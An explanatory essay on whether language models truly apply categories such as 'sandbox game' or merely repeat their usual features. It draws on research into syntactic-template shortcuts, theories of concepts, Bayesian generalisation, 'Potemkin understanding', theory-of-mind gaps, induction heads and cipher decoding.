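The word "not" and a pair of matching sentences are fairly easy cues to spot. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle, a sequence the researchers call a syntactic template. If a template is much more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole, a model might learn to treat the template as a sign of that subject.

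They tested this with five versions of each prompt, which they illustrate with the question about Paris:

- the exact wording, "Where is Paris located?"
- synonyms, "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- antonyms or words that break the meaning, "Where is Paris undefined?"
- a garbled version with random words, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- a paraphrase, "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

All of these versions except the paraphrase are meant to keep the template. Shaib and colleagues were surprised that a model answered "France" even to the garbled version.

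The model may have answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the string looks like a short question about Paris, and "France" is a reasonable guess at what the person wanted to know. People often send chatbots mistyped or badly translated questions, and they usually want an answer to the likeliest interpretation. The model could also have answered from the name alone, because "Paris" and "France" appear together in so much text. Neither explanation involves the order of the parts of speech, and this is a single example.

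The comparison between subject areas is stronger evidence. The researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They wrote a different template for each kind of fact, worded to state only that two things were connected. They then trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these sentences and tested whether the models could complete a sentence that used either the fact's usual template or one from another subject area. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 Instruct, the largest post-trained version tested, with examples from the template for places and their countries.

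| Version | Example of the wording | Own subject area | Another subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Garbled | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
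| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Repair can't explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.40, because the sentences in both columns of the top row are grammatical, mean roughly the same thing and are about the same places and people. The wording for another subject changed the answer, which would not have happened if the models had relied on the name alone. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne with "France" when the sentence followed the template for countries, and with "river" when it followed a template from another subject area.

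Because the researchers kept the wording neutral, only the sentence's form indicated whether they wanted a country, a genre or an author. "River" is also not obviously a wrong answer to a sentence that says only that two things are connected. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to treat wording as a sign of the subject, but not that they follow wording over a clear statement of what the user wants.

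Two other rows of the table limit the conclusion further. The garbled sentences have the same part-of-speech template but scored 0.13, so the model seems to have needed fluent wording as well. The high score for antonyms is weaker evidence that the model ignored meaning than it looks, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is more or less to be connected, which hardly changes the sentence's meaning. The researchers' other antonym examples, such as one with "rarely connects to", reverse the meaning more clearly.

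Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained. They had the models label tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset as positive, negative or neutral, using standard instructions from FlanV2, a public set of training tasks. Because they didn't know which instructions each model had seen with which tweets, they counted an instruction as "in-domain" for a tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" if it had not. They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 0.69 with the in-domain instructions and 0.36 with the cross-domain ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44, and OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 and 0.48. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

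These results are weaker than those for the Wikipedia facts. An instruction that confused a model about a particular tweet will often still confuse it after a few words change, so sorting the instructions by earlier success would produce some gap even if templates didn't matter. The samples also seem to have been tiny. All of GPT-4o's scores on this test fit 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain cases, which would make 0.69 and 0.36 equal to 11 out of 16 and 5 out of 14. With so few cases, chance could account for much of the difference.

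Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2, so they couldn't know whether a template and a subject appeared together in its training data. Only OLMo-2-7B had definitely trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the results may not apply to them. They also found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a request.

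### From labels to invented names

We can't use these error rates to estimate how often a chatbot would put "Online" in the name of a sandbox game. BERT learned its shortcuts from 1,210 labelled examples in one case and about 393,000 in the other, and had only two or three answers to choose from. A chatbot inventing a name draws on a vast amount of varied text and can choose almost any word, and there is no correct name to compare its choice with.

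The shortcuts were hard to notice because a shortcut and a proper understanding of the task lead to the same output as long as the cue and the meaning agree. BERT's 84 per cent on MultiNLI looked like skill at inference until McCoy and colleagues tested cases where the cue and the meaning disagreed. Similarly, names for an online sandbox game can't show whether a model is responding to "online" or only to "sandbox", because both words would favour the same ending. Names for an offline sandbox game can show the difference because "offline" and "sandbox" would favour different endings.

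Models also leave cues when they write sentences, which is closer to inventing names than choosing a label is. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models do the crowd workers' job of writing second sentences for each of the three answers. It then trained classifiers on the second sentences alone, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and these were again highly accurate. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on the other models' sentences than on sentences written by people, so the models may share some habits.

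A model that writes a sentence to fit a category tends to use words that give the category away. Each sentence can still be correct, since one with "no" in it can be a good contradiction. The fault is in the collection, which relies too heavily on a few ways of contradicting something, as Gururangan and colleagues said of the crowd workers' sentences. A list of ten names that all end in "Online" has the same fault.

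## How does applying a category differ from repeating its usual features?

A writer who understands a category can produce the same list of names as one who knows only which words usually accompany it. To tell the two writers apart, we need some account of what it means to have a concept of a sandbox game. Philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of categories, based on definitions, resemblances and explanations. Being online isn't essential to sandbox games on any of these accounts, though the reason differs.

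### Definitions

The traditional account is that a category has necessary and sufficient conditions. Every member meets the necessary conditions, and anything that meets all the sufficient conditions is a member. For example, a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. Geometry books discuss triangles, but a figure that meets these conditions would still be a triangle if no book had mentioned one.

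The earlier definition of a sandbox game has two such conditions. Players must be able to experiment with the game's systems, and they must be able to pursue their own goals. An online quiz with fixed questions meets neither condition.

Conditions that fit every case are hard to find. Breslin counts chess as a sandbox when the player is exploring what the rules allow, so the same game could be a sandbox for one player and not for another. *Grand Theft Auto* offers missions as well as free roaming, and the definition doesn't specify how much freedom is enough. Many everyday words are similarly hard to define. *Word Meanings*, a report on vocabulary and reading, calls the view that words are defined by such conditions the "standard model" because it underlies both common sense and much classroom teaching, but concludes that the consensus among scholars is to reject it.

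### Family resemblances

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things a word refers to need not all have something in common. They may resemble each other as members of a family do, where one pair shares features A and B, another shares B and C, and no feature is common to all. For example, *Minecraft* and *SimCity* both let players build, while *Minecraft* and *Grand Theft Auto* both let them wander around a large map.

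Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this idea on six everyday categories, such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. They chose 20 items from each category, ranging from the most typical to the least, and had 400 students each list the attributes of six items, with 90 seconds per item. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

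Four of the six categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. The items with the highest scores were also the ones that other students had rated as most typical. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94 in every category, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In later experiments, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings to control which strings shared letters. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people rated them as more typical.

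Resemblance to other members is only half of their account. A typical member also has few features in common with neighbouring categories. Rosch and Mervis relate this to cue validity, which measures how good a sign of a category a feature is:

cue validity = frequency of the feature in the category / its frequency in all relevant categories

"You eat it" was true of all 20 fruits, but it is a poor sign of fruit because it is also true of vegetables. Similarly, "Online" is a poor sign of a sandbox game because other kinds of games also have it in their titles. Of the 63 titles with "Online" on Wikipedia's list of MMORPGs, only four (about 6 per cent) belong to games identified earlier as sandboxes, though this is certainly an undercount.

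A language model choosing a name for a sandbox game needs the probability that a sandbox game's name contains a given word, not the probability that a game with that word in its name is a sandbox game. "Online" could therefore be quite common in the names of sandbox games and still be weak evidence that a game is one. Even the theory that gives the most weight to usual features doesn't support treating "Online" as a mark of the category.

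This research also helps explain why a characteristic feature can feel like a defining one. When Rosch and Mervis described their results, people often insisted that the members of a category must have many features in common, even when they couldn't name one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis think this happens because people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Someone whose best examples of sandbox games were *EVE Online*, *Albion Online* and *Wurm Online* might feel that sandbox games are online games.

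Typical answers are weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A person asked to name some birds will probably think of a robin before a penguin, even though they know that penguins are birds.

People don't judge how typical something is only by how often they encounter it. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* points out that its author sees rugs and tables every day, but a table is a much more typical piece of furniture than a rug. Likewise, a word that is frequent in a model's training text may not be the one people consider most typical.

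### Explanations

A list of shared features doesn't explain why those features go together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, critics objected that prototype theories describe concepts as adjusting passively to new examples, leaving little room for people to revise them deliberately. The alternative, called the theory-theory, is that people's concepts are parts of their informal theories about how things work.

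Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made an influential case for this view in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. Most people would conclude that the guest is drunk, although "jumps into pools fully dressed" probably isn't on anyone's list of drunk people's features. People reach that conclusion because being drunk would explain the jump.

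The features that often accompany a sandbox game have different explanations. Players can set their own goals because the game's systems respond to whatever they try, so the designer doesn't need to supply a fixed path or an ending. A network connection is there because the designer wanted people to play together, and the word "Online" is there because the publisher wanted buyers to know about the connection. Someone who understood these explanations would know that removing the connection removes the reason for the word but leaves the game a sandbox.

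This account doesn't say how much of an explanation a person must know, and many people can recognise a sandbox game without being able to say why its features belong together. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, propose that a single concept can be linked to several kinds of structure. On that view, the same person might use typical examples to think of names quickly and a definition to settle a dispute. That seems the most sensible position for sandbox games, because the three accounts are most useful for different tasks.

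### From usual features to defining ones

Children often go through a stage of relying on a category's usual features. In 1984, the psychologists Frank Keil and Nancy Batterman tested this by reading children two short stories for each word and asking whether the word applied. One story described something that had the usual features but lacked the defining ones, and the other did the reverse.

For "robber", one story was about a smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket who took the family's television. The parents no longer wanted it and had told him he could have it. The other was about a friendly woman who took something from the house without permission. Younger children tended to call the man a robber and deny that the woman was one, and older children tended to do the opposite. The researchers called this the characteristic-to-defining shift. It happened at different ages for different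 words, so it probably depends at least partly on what children know about each subject.

The cause of the shift is less clear. *Logical word learning*, a paper about kinship terms, offers several possible explanations. Children might switch from representing things as wholes to picking out the relevant features, or from storing examples to forming rules. Or their ability might stay the same while their conclusions improve as they see more data.

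*A rational constructivist account of the characteristic to defining shift* (2017) supports the last possibility with a computer model that balances the simplicity of a rule against its fit to the data. The researchers used real family trees and people's descriptions of the relatives on them. The model moved from typical properties to logical relations without any sudden change in how it represented or learned words. Characteristic features are a good guide at first, and their exceptions become clear only with more examples.

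Gentner and Rattermann (1991) discuss a similar change in how children understand analogies. Young children focus on descriptions of objects, while older children and adults focus on relations. In this sense, "Online" in a title describes an object, while the freedom that makes a game a sandbox is a relation between the player and the rules.

This doesn't show that language models go through the same stages as children. A model trains on far more words than any child hears, but training may do little to correct a rule whose exceptions are rare, as the loss calculation for "offline" showed. The stories are more useful as a template for experiments, because they separate a category's usual features from its defining ones.

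### When three examples suggest the wrong rule

Relying on "Online" could even be a sound inference if the only evidence were a few examples that all had it. Suppose a doctor knows only that one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A level of 70 might well be healthy too. But if eight healthy patients all have levels between 60 and 62, a level of 70 seems much less likely to be healthy, because a wide healthy range would probably have produced more varied levels.

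Bayesian models of generalisation express this as the size principle. If each example is a random draw from a category with s members, then the probability of drawing a particular sequence of n examples is

(1/s)^n

provided that they all belong to the category. The probability is higher for a smaller category, and the advantage multiplies with every example.

In an invented case, the world contains 1,000 sandbox games, of which 50 have "Online" in the title. A user gives a model three examples, and all three have the word. The broad rule is that the user's category includes all 1,000 games, and the narrow rule is that it includes only the 50. The three examples favour the narrow rule by a factor of

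(1/50)³ / (1/1,000)³ = 20³ = 8,000

The final odds are this factor times the prior odds, which express how plausible the rules were relative to each other before the examples. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 against the narrow rule, the final odds are 8 to 1 in its favour.

| Examples, all with "Online" | Factor for the narrow rule | Odds, narrow to broad | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
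| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 400 | 2 to 5 | 29% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 160 to 1 | 99.4% |

A learner who chose between only these two rules according to their probabilities, then wrote ten names using the chosen rule, would put "Online" in all ten about 89 per cent of the time. But if the fourth example were *Minecraft*, the probability of the narrow rule would drop to zero, because that rule allows only titles with "Online".

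The answer also depends on which rules the learner considers. Suppose 100 of the sandbox games are massively multiplayer, including all 50 with "Online" in their titles, and the learner considers the possibility that the user meant just those 100. This category is much more natural than the set of games with "Online" in their titles, so its prior odds against the broad rule might be 1 to 10. The three examples favour it over the broad rule by a factor of 10³, which brings the odds to 100 to 1 in its favour. The probability of the "Online" rule then falls from 89 to 7 per cent. The learner would probably conclude that the user wants names for online sandbox games, only about half of which have the word in their titles. In this way, knowing why features go together can keep a learner from choosing a superficial rule.

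These calculations assume random sampling. If someone chose games for another reason and then checked whether they were sandboxes, both rules would predict a "yes" for each of the three, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000. A biased source also changes the result. If the user copied the examples at random from a magazine that covers 60 sandbox games, 30 of them with "Online", each example would favour the narrow rule by a factor of only 2, and three examples would bring its odds to 8 to 1,000. A learner who didn't know about the magazine would wrongly calculate odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule.

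The names a model has already written are an even worse sample, because they are not new evidence about sandbox games. The urn formula given earlier for copying is also how a Bayesian learner with a certain prior would estimate the share of "Online" titles from random examples. That calculation would be reasonable for titles drawn from the real world, but not for names the model wrote itself.

The size principle is also only one theory of how people generalise. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) points out that leading models of categorisation and generalisation make qualitatively different predictions. For instance, models that add up a new item's similarity to each known example can't easily explain why extra examples would narrow a category. So even if a language model's output fits the size principle, we can't assume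 that the model follows it.

A learner can therefore soundly infer the narrow rule from a biased prompt if it knows nothing else about sandbox games and has no reason to suspect the bias. A model that has read about *Minecraft* as a sandbox game already has a counterexample, so it can't soundly infer that the rule holds for the category. It might still reasonably infer that a user who gives three "Online" titles likes that style of name. In the original illustration, though, the user gave no examples, so the model had no such preference to infer.

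### Signs that a model is applying the category

The accounts of categories suggest four things to look for. The test cases in the table are invented.

| Sign | Test case | Applying the category | Following the usual words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting atypical members | A single-player game about redesigning sewers, with no set goals | Calls it a sandbox game | Excludes it because it is unlike the familiar ones |
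| Rejecting lookalikes | *Sandbox Legends Online*, with one fixed sequence of quests | Says it isn't a sandbox game | Includes it because of its title |
| Responding to changed conditions | The user says that the game has no network connection | Stops suggesting "Online" | Keeps suggesting it |
| Giving reasons that govern the choice | The model says it used "Online" because players share a world, and the user removes the shared world | Drops the word | Keeps the word or finds another reason for it |

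Atypical members used to test a model should still be clear members. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture, but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these between sessions. A model that is inconsistent about whether *Grand Theft Auto* is a sandbox game may be no less consistent than a person.

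A test needs both atypical members and lookalikes. If it had only one kind, a model that always gave the same answer could score perfectly, as it could on one half of HANS. Adults often look past appearances when they classify objects. For example, they may classify something that looks like an umbrella by what its maker designed it to do.

A test that changes the prompt should look at which changes affect the names. The model should stop using "Online" if the game no longer has a network, but its names should change little if "sandbox game" is replaced with "a game where players experiment freely and set their own goals". A model that dropped "Online" after that rewording would be responding to the word "sandbox". One that dropped it after any change to the prompt might just be unstable.

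The reasons a model gives are the hardest sign to interpret, because an explanation can be true of the category without having influenced the choice. Their wording can still be informative. Adults accept that dogs should have four legs because they are dogs, but not that barns should be red because they are barns. Similarly, "this is a sandbox game, so players should be able to set their own goals" is a good reason, while "this is a sandbox game, so it should be called Online" is not. To test whether a reason governs the choice, one has to change the circumstances it mentions and see whether the choice changes.

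A model could pass one of these tests by luck or by using a different shortcut, but if it passed all four on cases unlike those in the training text, that would be much harder to explain without something that works like a concept. Failing one test isn't conclusive either, since people who have a concept sometimes fail to use it.

### Is pattern matching the opposite of reasoning?

In the Bayesian account, a single calculation can produce both judgements of similarity and rule-like decisions. Some psychologists attribute these to two separate processes, much as people often say that language models match patterns while humans reason. When many possible categories fit the examples about equally well, the calculation makes new items more or less likely to belong, as in judgements of similarity. When the examples strongly favour one category, the answer is almost a plain yes or no, as with a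 rule.

The same examples can also lead to different conclusions, depending on the category. If three healthy patients have hormone levels of 60, 30 and 50, then a level of 47 is probably healthier than 80, because it lies within their range. If 60, 30 and 50 are examples of a mathematical rule, then 80 is a better guess than 47, because all the examples are multiples of ten. Both conclusions depend on finding a pattern, but a different kind of pattern is relevant to each question.

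Applying the category of sandbox games also means responding to patterns, such as whether a game rewards whatever players try. The error in the ten names is that they follow a pattern in titles, when the task depends on how the games are played.

The contrast between applying a category and repeating its usual features still partly holds, because reasoning can combine conditions that have rarely or never occurred together. Suppose a user asks for names for an offline sandbox game about keeping bees on a submarine. Probably no text shows how often such games have "Online" in their titles, so a model can't rely on the frequency for that exact combination. It has to infer from "offline" that the usual word "Online" doesn't fit, even though the request also includes "sandbox".

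## Do models have concepts that they fail to apply?

A chatbot that ends the name of an offline sandbox game with "Online" might lack the concept of a sandbox game, or it might have the concept but not use it when choosing the name. In the second case, it could still explain, if asked, that a sandbox game doesn't need a network connection, and a different request may be enough to fix the error. A model that lacks the concept has to learn it.

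### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then use them. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent correct.

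The models had to use concepts in three ways. Classification meant deciding whether an example was an instance of the concept. Generation meant writing an instance that also met other requirements, such as a theme and a word to include. Editing meant changing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The table shows how often each model failed on concepts that it had defined correctly.

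| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The table shows the unscaled classification rates. The published rates are twice as high (0.55 overall) because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 1.

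In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The name doesn't quite fit this example, because GPT-4o had some knowledge of the rhyme scheme that it didn't use when it wrote the line. It could state the rule and tell that its own line broke it.

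Some of the other failures may have little to do with the concept. The average failure rate for generation across the seven models was 71 per cent in game theory, 40 per cent for literary techniques and 16 per cent for psychological biases. The game theory prompts were demanding. One type asked for a game whose equilibrium has a player choose an action with exactly a specified probability. A model could understand what an equilibrium is and still get the arithmetic wrong.

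Classification shows the reverse pattern, with the models wrong about psychological biases 35 per cent of the time and about game theory 21 per cent. The examples of biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

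### What a definition would show about a person

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a short test can reveal whether a person understands a concept. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

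They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept marks every possible use of it as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must have understood the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, and it could then agree with f* on all of S and differ elsewhere. Passing the test would therefore show much less about a model's understanding than about a person's.

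The logic is sound, but the experiment also assumes that a person who can define a concept correctly understands it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. It also complains that the researchers had no human baseline. The researchers published examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose the examples for that purpose and didn't give people the same tasks. The results therefore show that these models' definitions were a poor guide to how they would use a concept, but not how much better a guide people's definitions would be.

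The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often than 20 to 30 per cent of the time. That range is too low for two of the three tasks, because the post halves all the published rates but the researchers had doubled only the classification rates.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one definition was too easy a test. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed would correctly answer ten more classification questions. The stricter keystones predicted this only modestly better than a definition alone.

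A further test checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or conflicting ideas of it. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, the researchers showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A model with a consistent misconception would still classify the examples as it had when writing them. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier classifications about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. These two models' apparent grasp of a concept therefore depended on the task, and there may be no single answer to whether they "have" it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was correct.

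The researchers then automated the procedure, using questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. When a model got a question right, it had to write related questions, answer them both correctly and with subtle errors, and grade its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer. The researchers treat this as a failure to understand a concept, but it could equally be a mistake in counting generations.

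These rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do much better. A literature search found no studies that repeated these experiments on models released in 2026.

### What a reminder can recover

If a model has a concept but isn't using it, a hint should help. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* with questions about what people believe and how they will act. In a similar, invented example, a woman is buying a sealed carton of milk that has already gone sour. The model has to say whether she knows the milk is sour, and then whether she will pay for it or complain.

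Llama 3.1 8B identified the person's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent, so the model was favouring the wrong one, perhaps because people usually do complain about sour milk in text that mentions it. Adding a reminder of the person's state of mind to the prompt raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent.

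A model that stopped favouring the wrong answer and simply guessed would gain 21 of those 34 points. The other 13 suggest that the model could sometimes use what it had recognised. Saxena and colleagues conclude that such an improvement shows the ordinary score understated what the model could do, but doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The reminder points out that the woman's belief is relevant to what she does next, and knowing when a concept is relevant is arguably part of having it.

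Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Including an answered question from a related scenario raised Llama's score on behaviour to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0. The gap also varied a lot between tests. On a second set of stories it was at most 8.5 points for all three models, and on a third, Qwen2.5 7B did better at applying a mental state than at identifying one. All three were small open models with at most 20 billion parameters.

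In the sandbox example, the equivalent reminder would be to add "remember that the game has no network connection" to a prompt that already describes the game as offline. If that removed "Online" from the names, the model must already have been able to use the condition, even if it hadn't treated it as relevant to the title.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Researchers can also look inside a model for information that doesn't affect its answers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls information "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it is present in the model's internal activity but has no such effect.

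In one experiment, researchers arranged unrelated common words on a grid and gave a model a long sequence of them, produced by moving randomly between neighbouring cells. The prompt did not describe the grid, but the model picked up its layout. As the sequence went on, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between the representations roughly matched distances on the grid.

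Four open models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters reliably continued the sequence with a neighbouring word when it ran on directly. But they struggled to use the layout when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though only a few tokens separated the sequence from the reply. The models represented the layout about equally well in both cases, so they hadn't simply failed to learn it.

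In a second task, the models saw pairs of words linked by a rule, such as "move two cells down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They got at most about 40 per cent right on a grid of 16 words. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, which shows that these models could learn the rule from examples. They had difficulty applying it to a layout they had only inferred. Consistent with this, the models represented the layout less clearly at the words in the examples than at the same words in the original sequence.

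This is good evidence that a model can represent something without being able to use it a moment later. But the layouts were arbitrary and new to the models, whereas chatbots are trained on a lot of text about sandbox games. Lepori and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a condition that a user sets in the prompt than to what the model learned in training.

### Two ways of copying a word

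If models represent meanings, those meanings might reach the output by a different path from the words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found such a division among induction heads, the attention heads described earlier that help a model continue a repeated sequence. Some of these heads copy one token at a time, while others, called concept induction heads, carry the meaning of a whole word.

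To find the second kind, they used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave a model a prompt containing random tokens, then the word, then the same random tokens again, stopping where the word should begin a second time. A head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely there. A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely, even though "ax" comes one token later.

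To measure this, they recorded a head's output at that point and inserted it at the same position in a version of the prompt whose first half they had replaced with other random tokens. The head's score was the average change in the probability of the word's second token:

score = average of [P(second token, with the head's output inserted) − P(second token, without it)]

They did the same with random tokens and the next token to find the heads that copy token by token. The two rankings had few heads in common, and the two kinds of head attended to different places. Just before copying "windowpane", for instance, the token heads attended to its first token and the concept heads to its last, where a model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

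The researchers then disabled each group of heads by replacing the heads' output with their average output over unrelated text. The model had to read a list of ten words and write a matching list. The table summarises the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
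| Copy or capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copy random tokens | Little change | Fails |

Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. In Pythia 6.9B, the effect of disabling the token heads was less clear.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, keeping the meaning but moving phrases around and dropping a few words. Llama 3 rewrote a loop in a computer program as a single line that does the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a form of dyslexia in which brain injury leaves people able to grasp a word's meaning but not its spelling. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

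Another experiment supports the claim that the concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama 2 was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted output had changed the meaning of the translation without changing its language.

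So both routes exist, at least in models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that a language model only shuffles word forms, but it doesn't establish which route produced a given game name. If "Online" spread down the list by copying, either group of heads could have been responsible, since models could still copy English words with either group disabled. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, and "Online" is probably one. Copying from earlier in the list also can't explain the first "Online". Testing this would require disabling each group while a model was writing names. If the concept heads were responsible, disabling the token heads might leave a list that still suggested online play but varied the word, with endings such as "Connected" or "Multiplayer".

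Applying a category also requires more than carrying the meaning of a word. An attention head that moves the meaning of "sandbox" from the request to the answer could move the word's association with online play too.

### When only one answer is right

There is no correct name for a new game, so a likely word is never plainly a mistake. Decoding a cipher is different, because the rule fixes every letter of the answer and it makes no difference how natural the answer sounds. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used ciphers to test whether likely wording affects models even then. (McCoy also led the work on HANS.)

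In the cipher rot-13, each letter stands for the one 13 places away in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 text correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable string of words. The coded texts were about equally improbable, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the answers were. GPT-4 showed the same effect when reversing a list of words, with 97 per cent correct when the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it wasn't.

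The researchers took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with an unlikely word of similar spelling. When GPT-4 decoded these sentences incorrectly, it tended to put the likely word back. For example, it decoded "otters" as "others" in a sentence about collaborating with otters, and "beige responsibility" as "big responsibility."

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | coded text) ∝ p(coded text | answer) × p(answer)

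For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. When a model is unsure of its decoding, several answers fit the code to some degree, and the second factor can determine which one it gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct word, "otters", fits the code 9 times as well as "others", but "others" is 100 times as probable in that sentence. The odds are then 100 to 9 in favour of "others", so the model will usually get the word wrong.

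The 51 per cent may therefore overstate GPT-4's ability to decode the cipher as much as the 13 per cent understates it. A model that decodes most of the letters and fills in the rest with likely words will do well on probable sentences without having mastered the cipher. When GPT-4 had to decode rot-10, a much rarer cipher, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the encoded text and were famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

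The instructions also affected the answers. GPT-4 decoded the opening of a sentence about a decision as "This decryption", although "decryption" is much less common than "decision", so a preference for likely wording can't explain the error. The prompt was about ciphers, and words related to ciphers appeared in the answer, much as "yellow" led to school buses.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how often a task appears in text. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32 per cent of the time. The phrase "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order" in a large collection of web text. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. A model that can sort words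 forwards and numbers backwards presumably has what it needs to sort words backwards, so the 32 per cent score looks like a failure to apply an ability rather than a lack of one.

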